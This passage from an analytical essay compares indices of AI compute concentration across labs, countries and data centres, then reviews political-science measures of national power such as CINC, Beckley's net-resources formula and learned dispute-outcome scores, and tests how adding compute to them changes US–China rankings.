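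The choice of actors matters far more. The table below applies both indices to the five labs and to countries, using Epoch AI's figures of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. The small labs and the even split of the remaining 18% are invented for illustration.

| Actors counted | N | Largest share | HHI | CON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five labs | 5 | 28% | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| The same, plus five small labs with 1% each | 10 | 27% | 0.20 | 0.33 |
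| United States and China only | 2 | 88% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| United States, China, and the rest as one actor | 3 | 72% | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| United States, China, and 18 countries with 1% each | 20 | 72% | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Adding five small labs lowers the HHI slightly and doubles CON. Both results are defensible. An economist would say the market is less concentrated because five new firms have entered it. Ray and Singer considered a region where one country has 90% of the military aircraft. If the number of countries rises from three to five and that country keeps its 90%, the aircraft are held by a fifth of the countries instead of a third, so inequality has arguably gone up. Someone who worries about what the leading labs could do to everyone else might prefer CON, while someone who wants to know how many independent developers there are should prefer the HHI.

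The last two rows use the same data for the United States and China and differ only in how they treat everyone else, yet CON rises from 0.58 to 0.71. A CON score for compute depends mostly on the choice of actors, so anyone quoting one should list them.

CON is also 0 whenever the countries being compared have equal shares, however many there are, which seems wrong for judging threat. If the United States and China each had half of the world's compute, CON between them would be 0, the same as for ten countries with a tenth each. The HHI would be 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Most people would call a world with two AI powers more concentrated than a world with ten, and would expect the two worlds to be dangerous in different ways. Ray and Singer thought zero was the right answer because they were measuring inequality.

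A lab's share of compute depends on the comparison group. *Measuring national power* (2004) showed mathematically that when states enter or leave a group, this introduces errors into measures of a state's power relative to the others. The same problem affects measures of AI labs' compute. OpenAI has 28% of the five labs' compute, but about 11% of all the AI compute in operation if that total was 16 million H100e. If thousands of small users split the compute that the five labs don't use, the HHI for all users is only about 0.03.

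Merging actors raises the HHI. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and the four other hyperscalers (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together own about 46%. If those four had equal shares and every other owner were small, the HHI for owners would be about 0.12. Counting by country instead gives at least 0.53, mostly because so many of these companies' chips are in the United States. Which figure is relevant depends on whether the US government could direct how those companies use their chips, which can't be determined from data on chips.

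### Concentration from chip factories to finished models

Fabrication is the most concentrated stage of the chip supply chain. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, so any concentration index for this stage is close to its maximum. Design is less concentrated. Nvidia leads, but at the end of 2025 Google owned TPUs equal to almost 4 million H100 equivalents, about a fifth of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's shipments.

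Huawei is much further behind. Epoch AI's overview *Geopolitics of AI* puts the company's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and suggests about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. In that case, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and to get about nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, for a total advantage of about 100 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China made for it, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

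Ownership of chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the four largest hyperscalers, though that figure excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

Use is more spread out than ownership. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five leading labs together probably used less than half. These shares could grow quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% between them and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doubts that chipmakers could sustain this, because once the labs had no more of other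 people's compute to take over, they would depend on total production growing faster.

The United States has received 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022, measured by location, and China has received about 10%, including the chips it makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which used an older dataset, attributed about 75% of the performance of large AI systems to the United States and 15% to China. The older dataset covers only large systems, so comparing the two figures for China does not show that its share fell by a third. In the older data, companies' share of the total had grown while that of governments and universities had shrunk. Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, which used to be leaders in supercomputing, have only marginal roles in AI.

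China had about 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips and King's lower bound for rented ones. That was roughly an eighth of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews, reports a later, higher estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute estimated that China had access to 4.6 million H100e in 2026, about 1 million of it through foreign clouds, and would have 8.8 million in 2027. World supply was also growing fast, so the higher count does not by itself mean a higher share.

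### The largest sites

Some analysts compare single data centers instead of national totals, because a developer can train a model more easily on chips in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and draws 170 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100e, so Horinger has about 7% as much.

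Horinger's chips limit its compute. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish article on the findings, reports that the site holds around 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing for the same electricity, so a Chinese data center with as much power as an American one would have 40% of the compute. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should have 3.7 million by then. If both projections hold, Horinger's compute will have fallen to about 4% of that of Hyperion, the largest site.

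The 7% figure can mislead, because Horinger isn't China's largest data center. Epoch AI's table of sites gives Alibaba's center at Zhangbei about 130,000 H100e as of January 2026, or 12% of Colossus 2. The largest cluster that Chinese companies use may be in Malaysia, where a data center at Nusajaya, Johor, had an estimated 280,000 H100e in the same month. The table doesn't name the Malaysian site's users, but if they are Chinese, Colossus 2 is about four times as large as the largest site Chinese companies use, rather than fourteen times.

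The largest American site is often overtaken. The record size has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held the record at some point. The largest site can also serve several developers; the listed users of Colossus 2 are SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

### Counting large models

Another approach is to count the models trained on the hardware instead of the hardware itself. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. It assigns each model to the countries where its authors' institutions are located. A model with authors in the United States and China counts once for each country, so the national totals can add up to more than the actual number of models.

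Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* avoids double counting models attributed to more than one country by dividing each model's training compute equally among its countries. On that basis, the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models as of August 2026. Weighting models by compute shows more concentration than counting them equally, because Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, contributes as much to the total as 5,000 models at 10^23 FLOP.

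By mid-2025, more than 30 AI models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to *Compute & Hardware*, an online compilation of AI data. That is roughly the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, and it is also the threshold used in the European Union's AI Act.

All these counts miss models whose developers keep their training compute secret, and the largest models are probably the most likely to be missing. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Yet the largest training run it knew of in 2026 was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model. Unless growth stopped abruptly, some developer has trained a larger model without disclosing its compute. A count of models above 10^26 FLOP would therefore depend as much on which companies publish their figures as on which ones have large models.

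### Is concentration dangerous?

Whether a high concentration of compute is bad news depends on what one is afraid of.

The largest holder's share of compute and its lead over the second largest are more useful than CON or the HHI for judging whether a single holder could dominate the rest. A country with 72% of the world's compute could run many more copies of a model than all its rivals combined. No lab is in that position, and it isn't even clear whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had the most compute at the end of 2025.

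Concentration also creates a chokepoint, which an enemy could attack or a supplier could close. In this case, a high share is dangerous mainly to those who depend on the holder. TSMC doesn't dominate anyone with AI, but an invasion or blockade of Taiwan would cut off most of the world's new AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors. Scarcity also gives more leverage to the countries that control supply. CNAS (2026) argued in May that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute, giving the United States both more leverage and more reason to be careful about where each chip goes.

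Data centers are much less of a chokepoint than chip factories. In late December 2025, the largest was Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which had about 470,000 H100e, or 3% to 4% of the world's operating total. Destroying it would have badly hurt Anthropic, which uses it, but would have left the United States far ahead of every other country.

Concentration can also make the world safer, because it leaves fewer actors to watch. If only five companies could train the most capable models, a government could send inspectors to all of them, and the companies could conceivably agree to slow down. Both would be much harder with fifty companies. But the benefit is temporary for any given level of ability. More than 30 models had passed the scale of GPT-4 within about two years of its release. A count of training runs also leaves out everyone who downloads an open-weight model.

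The same rise in a concentration index could mean a greater danger of domination or a blockade, and less danger that some obscure developer builds something harmful. A chokepoint can also reduce one danger while increasing another. TSMC's position makes export controls on chips workable, but it also gives China a reason to care who controls Taiwan.

### Concentration and war between major powers

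International relations scholars have debated a similar question for decades, with much more data. *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (Singer, Bremer and Stuckey, 1972) used CON to test two rival theories. In one, concentrated power keeps the peace because everyone can see who would win a war, so the weak give way. In the other, a more even distribution keeps the peace because leaders become cautious when nobody can be confident of winning.

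They measured each major power's share of military, industrial and demographic resources every five years from 1820 to 1965 and calculated CON from the shares. They then compared CON with the amount of war involving major powers in the following years. Each theory fitted one century, as there tended to be less war when power was more evenly spread in the nineteenth century and when it was more concentrated in the twentieth.

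This could mean that the effect of concentration depends on circumstances that changed around 1900, such as how alliances worked, or it could be due to chance. Five-year intervals over 145 years give only about thirty observations, roughly fifteen for each century, and the two world wars account for much of the fighting in the twentieth-century group.

Researchers kept using the index anyway. International Futures (IFs), a long-range forecasting model at the University of Denver, calculates four versions of power concentration by Ray and Singer's method and uses changes in concentration as an input to its forecasts of threat between states. In *Measuring the concentration of military power in the international geopolitical system*, Bunyavejchewin, Thavornyutikarn and colleagues applied the method to military indicators alone to see how the COVID-19 pandemic had affected the distribution of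 power.

The harshest assessment of the index, *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict* (Ray and Bentley, 2010), was co-written by one of its inventors. Ray and Bentley reviewed almost four decades of research on CON and war. They found that results had been inconsistent from one analysis to the next, although a recent book had called CON the single most potent predictor of conflict between states. They also found that the theories connecting concentration to conflict tended to be "implausible or illogical". They blamed researchers for putting variables into their models without a good enough reason to expect those variables to matter, and did not blame the formula.

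That criticism applies even more strongly to AI compute. Ray and Bentley were writing about a variable that others had tested against a century and a half of wars, and researchers still disagreed about whether it was associated with more war or less. The data on who owns AI chips begin in 2022, and no conflict has been decided by AI compute to compare them with. Until someone can explain why a particular distribution of compute should make an attack or an attempt at domination more likely, a rising CON score is not enough to show that the threat has grown.

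## How security research measures national power

Political scientists have long measured countries' power by adding up their resources, and they can check these measures against two centuries of wars and disputes. Much of this work uses data from the Correlates of War project, which J. David Singer founded in 1963 to study war statistically. The shares used in the CON index of concentration also came from this project. The project's own index of national power is still the standard one, although critics have found many problems with it.

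Researchers count resources because they can't observe power itself. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in 1957 as A's ability to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Measuring this requires knowing what B would have done without A's influence, which Williams's online textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* calls almost impossible when A and B are countries. Counts of soldiers, steel or chips are therefore proxies for power.

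### The Composite Index of National Capability

The project's index, known as CINC, is the average of a state's shares of six world totals:

- total population
- urban population
- military personnel
- military spending
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption

CINC = (sum of the six shares) ÷ 6

The score runs from 0 to 1, and the scores of all states in a year add up to roughly 1. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) gives a worked example. If a state has 300,000 soldiers and the world has 20 million, its share of military personnel is 0.015. A state whose six shares are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076 has a score equal to their average, 0.031, which means it holds about 3% of the world's material capabilities. The largest share, 0.076, accounts for about 40% of that score.

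An error in a single component can therefore change a state's score a lot. *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the Correlates of War Project's page for its current data (1816 to 2022), describes a typo in an earlier release that gave Russia 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of about 1 million. That one wrong value, among some 72,000, raised Russia's score from 0.05 to 0.11. Missing figures also affect scores, because the project averages whatever shares remain. About 83% of the scores in the 2017 documentation use all six components, and a few use only two or three.

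The six components look old-fashioned because the project chose measures that meant roughly the same thing in 1816 as they do now. It left out geography because the effect of geography depends on which two countries one compares. An island is hard to invade, but also less able to threaten others with invasion. It left out the quality of political institutions because institutions affect how efficiently a state uses its resources, which the project treats separately from how much it has.

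The Correlates of War Project also warns that power and material capabilities "are not identical". It intended the index to reflect what scholars agreed were the main components of capability, not to be the best predictor of success in diplomacy or war. Many researchers have nevertheless treated CINC as a measure of who would win.

### Strange rankings

In the 2007 data, China scores 0.199 and the United States 0.142, which would make China 40% more powerful. India has more than half the American score and three times Germany's. Some of the rankings lower down are harder to believe:

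| Ranked higher | CINC, 2007 | Ranked lower | CINC, 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea | 0.0129 | Canada | 0.0107 |
| Bangladesh | 0.0081 | Taiwan | 0.0080 |
| Syria | 0.0045 | Israel | 0.0036 |
| Eritrea | 0.0022 | Finland | 0.0021 |

By 2007 Israel had defeated Syria in several wars. Taiwan already had the world's leading contract chipmaker, which affects CINC only through the electricity it uses.

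Three of the six components count people, and together they make up half of the score. A country with a fifth of the world's population, city dwellers and soldiers, but no steel, energy or military budget, would score 0.10. That would have put it third in the world in 2007, ahead of India. Steel also counts for as much as military spending. China made more than a third of the world's steel in 2007, which alone added about 0.06 to its score, more than Japan's total.

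The index also gives a soldier or a ton of steel the same value in every country. The project's documentation calls this assumption "sometimes questionable" but says that weighting countries differently would raise questions the project was not ready to address.

One response is to choose better components. *Relative National Power (POWER) Codebook* (Moyer, Markle and colleagues, 2024) describes several indices from the University of Denver, the home of the International Futures model. One of these, the Global Power Index, gives 20% each to military spending, GDP and a measure of diplomatic weight for years since 2005, and 5% each to eight other components, including nuclear weapons, trade and research spending.

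This list suits the present day better, but the weights are still judgments, and they change over time. Steel and energy consumption make up 50% of the index until 1944, 45% from 1945 to 1959, and nothing from 1960. A country's score could therefore jump in 1960 even if the country itself hadn't changed. CINC avoids that problem by using the same six components for two centuries, but as a result it still counts steel and leaves out semiconductors.

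### Subtracting the costs

The political scientist Michael Beckley sees a more basic problem than the choice of components. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), he argues that population, GDP and similar totals mislead because they are gross figures, which count a country's assets without deducting its liabilities. A large population provides workers and soldiers, but it also has to be fed, housed and policed. Only a country's net resources, those left after such costs, are available for use against a rival.

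Beckley divides the costs into production, welfare and security. A country may use enormous amounts of labor and raw material to produce its output. It must keep its people alive and reasonably healthy. It also has to keep order at home and guard its borders, so an army of a million may have few soldiers to spare for a foreign war.

Nobody has direct figures for all these costs over two centuries. Beckley therefore uses a proxy that he takes from the economic historian Paul Bairoch:

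net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per capita

GDP represents the size of a country's economy, and GDP per capita represents its efficiency. Suppose one country has a billion people who each produce $4,000 a year and another has 100 million who each produce $40,000. Both have a GDP of $4 trillion, but the second has ten times the GDP per capita.

In the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for 1870, China's GDP was almost twice Britain's, but Britain's GDP per capita was about six times China's. Multiplying GDP by GDP per capita puts Britain ahead by about three to one, which fits the outcome of their nineteenth-century wars much better than GDP alone does.

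But the formula is crude. It doesn't subtract anything, and it equals GDP squared divided by population, so if two countries have the same GDP, the one with twice as many people has half the power. A country of 10 million people producing $50,000 each would equal a country of a billion producing $5,000 each. That might be about right for building advanced aircraft, but most generals would surely prefer the billion people in a long land war. Beckley's argument about costs doesn't imply that size and efficiency should have exactly equal weight.

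Surplus domestic product, which the political scientists Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz proposed in 2020, is GDP minus what it would cost to keep the whole population alive at bare subsistence. They reason that a government can't buy weapons, or comforts for its people, with the resources those people need to avoid starving. If subsistence costs $1,000 per person a year, a country of a billion people with a GDP of $1.2 trillion has a surplus of only $200 billion, while a country of 50 million with a GDP of $1 trillion has a surplus of $950 billion.

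Surplus domestic product and Beckley's formula deal with the same problem, but they give different results for countries that are neither very poor nor rich. Once people produce much more than they need to survive, subtracting subsistence makes little difference, so surplus domestic product is nearly the same as GDP. Beckley's formula still lowers a country's score for being less productive than its rivals, whatever its level of income.

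The table below shows how much this matters for China and the United States in 2007. It uses approximate World Bank figures for GDP ($3.55 trillion and $14.5 trillion) and population (1.32 billion and 301 million), and assumes that subsistence costs $1,000 per person a year. Prices are lower in China, so converting its GDP to dollars at the exchange rate understates its output. For illustration, the last column assumes that correcting for this doubles China's GDP.

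| Measure | China as % of US, at market exchange rates | China as % of US, with Chinese GDP doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CINC | 140% | 140% |
| GDP | 25% | 49% |
| Surplus domestic product | 16% | 41% |
| GDP × GDP per capita | 1.4% | 5.5% |

China's power relative to the United States differs by a factor of a hundred between the first row and the last, though both rows cover the same year. The price correction raises both GDP and GDP per capita, which Beckley's measure multiplies together, so a correction that doubles China's GDP quadruples its score.

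Williams compared many measures of power and found that they are all strongly correlated, so choosing one over another is unlikely to make a large difference to a researcher's results. This is consistent with the table. Most pairs of countries are very unequal, and any measure will put the United States far above Malta. The measures differ mainly for pairs of large countries with very different incomes, which include the pairs that people worry about most.

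### Three tests of net resources

Beckley tested his measure in three ways. He first looked at long rivalries between great powers in which one side had more gross resources and the other more net resources: Britain and China from 1839 to 1911, Japan and China from 1874 to 1945, Germany and Russia from 1891 to 1917, and the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In each, the side with more net resources generally prevailed.

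The gross measures failed most clearly in the Cold War. CINC ranked the Soviet Union above the United States for most of the 1970s and 1980s. In 1977 the former CIA official Ray Cline published an index that put Soviet power at twice the American level. He added up population and territory, economic strength and military strength, then multiplied the total by his own ratings of each country's strategy and national will. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Cline's mistake shows that adding intangible factors can make an index less accurate, because the analyst may overrate a rival's determination.

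Four rivalries are too few to establish much, and China is the loser in two of them. The result can also depend heavily on when a rivalry is said to begin and end. The German-Russian case ends in 1917, as Russia was leaving the First World War in defeat. By Maddison's estimates for 1940, Germany had a slightly smaller GDP than the Soviet Union but about two and a half times its GDP per capita, which gives Germany an advantage of more than two to one on Beckley's measure. Germany lost the war that followed, though it was also fighting Britain and the United States by then, so this is not a clean counterexample.

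The second test avoids most of this problem by using many more cases. Beckley checked how often the side with more resources won in wars and lesser military disputes between two states from 1816 to 2010. GDP × GDP per capita predicted the winner 8 to 10 percentage points more often than the gross measures did for wars, and 6 points more often for disputes. The side with fewer resources still won about 20% to 30% of the time.

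An improvement of 8 to 10 percentage points is useful, but it amounts to few wars. The Correlates of War list has only 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, and many had more than two participants. Ten percent of the whole list would be nine or ten wars, so the improvement among two-sided wars must amount to fewer than that. Reclassifying a few outcomes could shrink it noticeably. The improvement for disputes is smaller but probably less fragile, because there are far more disputes.

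For his third test, Beckley reran statistical models from recent articles in leading journals, replacing each model's measure of power with his own. Most of the models then fit the data better. This is weaker evidence than the second test, since power was often only one of many variables in these models, and a better fit to the data used to estimate a model doesn't guarantee better predictions.

Overall, the evidence supports measuring power by net rather than gross resources, and the reasoning is persuasive even if the formula is arbitrary. The distinction also applies to AI, where a country's total chip count is a gross figure.

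### Learning the weights from past disputes

CINC weights its six components equally because nobody had a good reason to choose other weights. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) uses a computer to work out how the components should be combined.

The usual way to compare two states is the capability ratio, which is one state's CINC score divided by the sum of both. In 2007, for example, China's ratio against the United States was 0.199 ÷ 0.341, or 0.58, and Israel's against Syria was 0.45. Carroll and Kenkel found that this ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how military disputes end.

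They then trained an ensemble, a combination of several machine-learning models, to predict the outcomes of past disputes from the separate components for each pair of states. This meant some components could count more than others, and an extra soldier could be worth more to one army than to another. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score estimates each side's chance of winning a dispute between the two states. It predicted outcomes about ten times better than the capability ratio.

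Both measures use the same data, so most of CINC's failure at this task must come from its formula. Counts of soldiers, steel and people contain information about who wins, but averaging six shares discards much of it.

The gross measures in Beckley's test picked winners a good deal more often than chance, but the capability ratio is close to useless here because the task is different. Most military disputes end in a stalemate, and the DOE method has to predict stalemates as well as victories. Knowing which side is stronger helps to predict who won a dispute that had a winner, but it helps little in predicting whether a dispute will have one.

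The choice of measure can also change a study's conclusions. In 2008, the political scientist William Reed and colleagues examined how conflict depends on whether states' power matches the benefits they get from the existing order. Carroll and Kenkel repeated the analysis with DOE scores and found, contrary to the original article, that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had most of the power. They also replaced the standard measure in 18 other studies, which usually improved the models' fit to the data used to build them and to data held back for testing.

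Beckley objects that scores of this kind are built from the outcomes they are supposed to explain. If a model is trained on past disputes to find which mixtures of resources winners tend to have, it is circular to say that a state won because its score was high. This is a serious problem for explaining why states win, but it matters much less for forecasting. Forecasts are tested on disputes that were not used to train the model, and on those the DOE score does clearly better than CINC.

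A learned score needs a long record of past contests. Its weights come from a period when steel and soldiers decided wars, and they might not apply to a new kind of resource. AI compute has no such record yet, so anyone who combines it with other resources in a score has to choose the weights by judgment, as CINC's designers did.

### Turning resources into usable force

The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, took a different approach in a study for the US Army, *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (Tellis, Bially and colleagues, 2000). The study started from two failures of the usual totals. Some indices had classed the Soviet Union and Iraq as fairly significant powers, but the Soviet Union collapsed from within and Iraq's forces proved ineffective when they had to fight.

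Tellis and colleagues blame the habit of treating a country as a container of resources. In their framework, national power has three parts:

- National resources are technology, enterprise, skilled people, capital and physical resources.
- National performance is how well the state and society turn those resources into something usable. It depends on outside pressure, on how effectively the government can act, and on the ideas that guide it.
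- Military capability is the force that results, including how well it can actually fight.

The third part includes a second conversion, in which an army must turn the money, people and equipment its government provides into an effective force through strategy, training and organization. The result also depends on relations between generals and civilian leaders and on the army's willingness to try new methods, so two states with identical budgets could end up with very different armies.

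This framework can explain cases that CINC can't, but it can't be tested in the same way. Tellis and colleagues say that it allows no "automatic computation" of a country's power and suits the close study of a few major states, one at a time. Some of the information it requires may be too difficult for intelligence agencies to collect. Hindsight may also distort its results. Analysts who know that the Soviet Union collapsed can easily find weaknesses in its institutions that explain why, but an analyst writing in 1977 could have used the same headings to reach Cline's conclusion.

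Still, any count of resources leaves out this conversion step, and the omission is probably worst for new technologies, which armies are still learning to use. Chips would belong under national resources in the framework, but whether they add to a state's power would depend on the other two parts.

### Why weaker states sometimes win

If the side with fewer resources wins 20% to 30% of contests, the state with more resources has odds of winning between about two to one and four to one. This is a real advantage, but a government would be rash to treat victory as certain.

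Some of the upsets come from bad measurement or poor conversion of resources. Others happen because the weaker side cares more about the outcome. The United States had vastly more resources than North Vietnam by any of these measures, but the war mattered far more to the North Vietnamese government, which was prepared to accept losses that the American public was not. Political scientists call this willingness "resolve". A state also rarely uses all its resources in a single conflict, because it may have other enemies to deter or have to send its army across an ocean.

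A selection effect also biases the historical record. States choose which disputes to enter, and a weak state that expects to lose will often give in before there is anything for researchers to record. Suppose the stronger side would prevail in 90 of 100 disagreements, but the weaker side foresees this and concedes early in 80 of those 90. Only 20 disagreements become open disputes, and the stronger side wins 10 of them. A measure of power that was right 90% of the time would then appear to be right only half the time.

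The record of disputes can therefore make material capabilities look less important than they are. Beckley's success rates and Carroll and Kenkel's finding about the capability ratio both describe disputes that took place, which are the ones whose outcome was most likely to be in doubt. A state can also use superior power to get its way without a dispute, and the data don't record those cases. People who worry about domination through AI worry about this quiet coercion as well as war.

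Power measures are also worse at predicting whether a conflict will happen than who would win it. Williams used CINC scores for pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014 to test two theories. The first is that a balance of power keeps the peace, because a state that is much stronger than others will impose its will on them. The second is that weaker, rising powers are the main source of war. Williams found that the stronger country in a pair started confrontations more often, which supports the first theory, but that unequal pairs had fewer confrontations, which supports the second.

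Williams says he doesn't know why the results conflict, but they may be compatible. Unequal pairs of countries could fight less often because the weaker side usually gives in, while the stronger side starts most of the confrontations that do occur.

In either case, the effect of power was very small. Williams estimates that a country with ten times another's CINC score has about 21% higher odds of starting a confrontation with it in a given year than a country with an equal score. Being neighbors multiplies the odds by about 23.

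## Adding AI compute to indices of national power

The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) includes steel production but not AI chips. Newer indices that rank countries on AI or advanced technology try to include computing power, but most measure it badly because good figures exist for only a few countries. How much weight it should get is also a matter of judgment.

### Supercomputers in place of AI chips

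Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, ranked 25 countries for Harvard's Belfer Center. Semiconductors make up 35% of the total score, AI 25%, biotechnology 20%, space 15% and quantum technology 5%. To get these weights, they rated each field from one to five on six criteria, such as geopolitical significance and supply chain risk. The AI score has eight parts:

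| Part of the AI score | Weight | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic resources | 20% | Private funding for AI |
| Human capital | 20% | AI publications |
| Algorithms | 15% | Notable machine-learning models |
| Computing power | 15% | Supercomputers on the TOP500 list |
| Data | 15% | Internet users and broadband connections |
| Accuracy of top models | 10% | How often a country's models beat others in tests |
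| Global role | 2.5% | Part played in AI summits and agreements |
| Regulation | 2.5% | AI laws passed |

To add up such different things, Rosenbach and colleagues rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1:

score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If the leading country has 160 supercomputers and the last has none, a country with 40 scores 0.25. Computing power makes up 15% of a field that makes up 25% of the total, so it is worth at most 3.75 points out of 100, and the country with 40 gets 0.94 points. The leader gets the full 3.75 whether it has four times as many supercomputers as the runner-up or just one more.

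Supercomputers are also a poor guide to AI compute. The TOP500 list ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, which is useful for simulating the weather but not for running a chatbot. Owners choose whether to submit their machines, and many of the largest AI data centers have never appeared on the list. Chinese operators have mostly stopped taking part. The Belfer index also counts every listed machine equally, regardless of size. Rosenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the list misses AI-specific computing. They say that estimates of each country's total compute might be more useful, but that most cover only the United States and China.

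Chips have much more influence through the semiconductor score. Chip design and design tools alone make up 11.4% of the total, three times as much as computing power. Fabrication makes up only 3.5%, and it is measured by a country's share of all chipmaking capacity rather than of the advanced capacity needed for AI chips. The United States ranks first in 2025, followed by China, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Germany. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, ranks seventh.

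Stanford University's index covers only AI, and its 2024 edition had 42 indicators in eight groups. According to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), the weights were the median of those proposed by four senior members of the team. Research and development got 29%, the economy 23% and infrastructure 17%. The rest went to policy, education, responsible AI, diversity and public opinion, where a country can gain points when its people post about AI on social media.

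Two of the four infrastructure indicators, the number of supercomputers and their combined speed, come from the TOP500 list. A third is internet speed. The fourth is exports of semiconductor devices, but its definition lists diodes, transistors and light-sensitive devices, which fits solar cells better than AI processors. The Stanford team considered infrastructure critical but gave it, and therefore compute, less weight because they had no data on things like data centers.

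In that edition, which used 2023 data, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17, the United Kingdom 27.21 and India 25.54. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, extended the data to 2024 and reduced the number of indicators, to 23 according to the news site AI Spectrum India. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* reported the new scores as 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China, 21.59 for India and 17.24 for South Korea. This ranking is still current, though Stanford HAI promised an update by the end of the year in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

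The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates and advises for Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a method for making rankings, but no standard ranking or weight for compute. It sorts the relevant factors into science and technology, human capital, governance, and economy. An analyst first asks policymakers what outcome they care about, then picks indicators relevant to it, analyzes the data and develops policy options. GAO's example ranks countries by their ability to influence global AI standards, for which chips are presumably not the main factor.

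GAO's order of work is right for judging threats. A ranking of the danger that one state will dominate its rivals would give compute a large weight and social media posts none. But an analyst with so much freedom can also choose the indicators that give the answer a client wants.

### How far the weights decide the result

Both the Belfer and Stanford tools let users change the weights. The United States leads in all five fields of the Belfer index, so it stays first however the fields are weighted. Changing the weights within a field, however, can move it out of first place. Rosenbach and colleagues found that China led in human capital and data, so a user who gave all the weight in AI to those two parts would put China first.

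Changing the weight of compute would also leave America's lead in the Stanford index intact. Infrastructure is worth at most 17 points, and the United States was 30 points ahead of China in the 2024 edition, so it would still have led if the team had left infrastructure out. Small changes matter a lot further down the ranking, where only nine points separated the United Kingdom in third place from Singapore in tenth, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was ahead of France by 0.18 points. Dividing by population changes even the top of the list, putting Luxembourg first and the United States third.

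India's ranking suggests that the choice of indicators can matter as much as anything India does. India ranked fourth in the 2024 edition and third in the 2025 edition, but AI Spectrum India reported that it had climbed from seventh. If the new method puts India seventh for the earlier year, the change of method alone lowered its ranking for that year by three places.

Choosing different indicators can also reverse the order of the top two countries. The Critical Technology Tracker, run by the Australian think tank ASPI, measures only research, by counting the most-cited 10% of papers in each field. According to a University of Utah summary, the 2025 update had China leading in 66 of 74 technologies and the United States in eight. In March 2026, ASPI described China as moving toward a monopoly in most fields. Rosenbach and colleagues use ASPI's data as one of many inputs, and they rank the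 United States first in every field.

### Compute as a seventh component of CINC

CINC is simple enough to show exactly what adding compute does. The obvious way is to include a country's share of the world's compute as a seventh component:

new score = (6 × CINC + compute share) ÷ 7

With the 2007 CINC scores and recent compute shares of 10% for China and 72% for the United States, the calculation is:

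- China: (6 × 0.199 + 0.10) ÷ 7 = 0.185
- United States: (6 × 0.142 + 0.72) ÷ 7 = 0.225

China drops from first to second. This calculation mixes data from years far apart, so it illustrates the effect of weighting but can't show which country is stronger today. The next table gives the results for other compute weights, with the six original components sharing the remaining weight equally.

| Weight on compute | China | United States |
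| --- | --- | --- |
| None (CINC as it is) | 0.199 | 0.142 |
| 3.75%, as in the Belfer index | 0.195 | 0.164 |
| 8.4% | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| 14.3%, as a seventh equal component | 0.185 | 0.225 |
| 50% | 0.150 | 0.431 |

The two countries have equal scores when compute has a weight of about 8.4%. China stays ahead if compute counts half as much as steel, but not if it counts as much as steel. Nobody has evidence that could show which weighting is right.

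More accurate chip counts would not put China ahead of the United States. The United States has 72% of the world's compute, so China could have at most 28%. Even that share would raise China's seven-part score only to 0.211, below the American score of 0.225.

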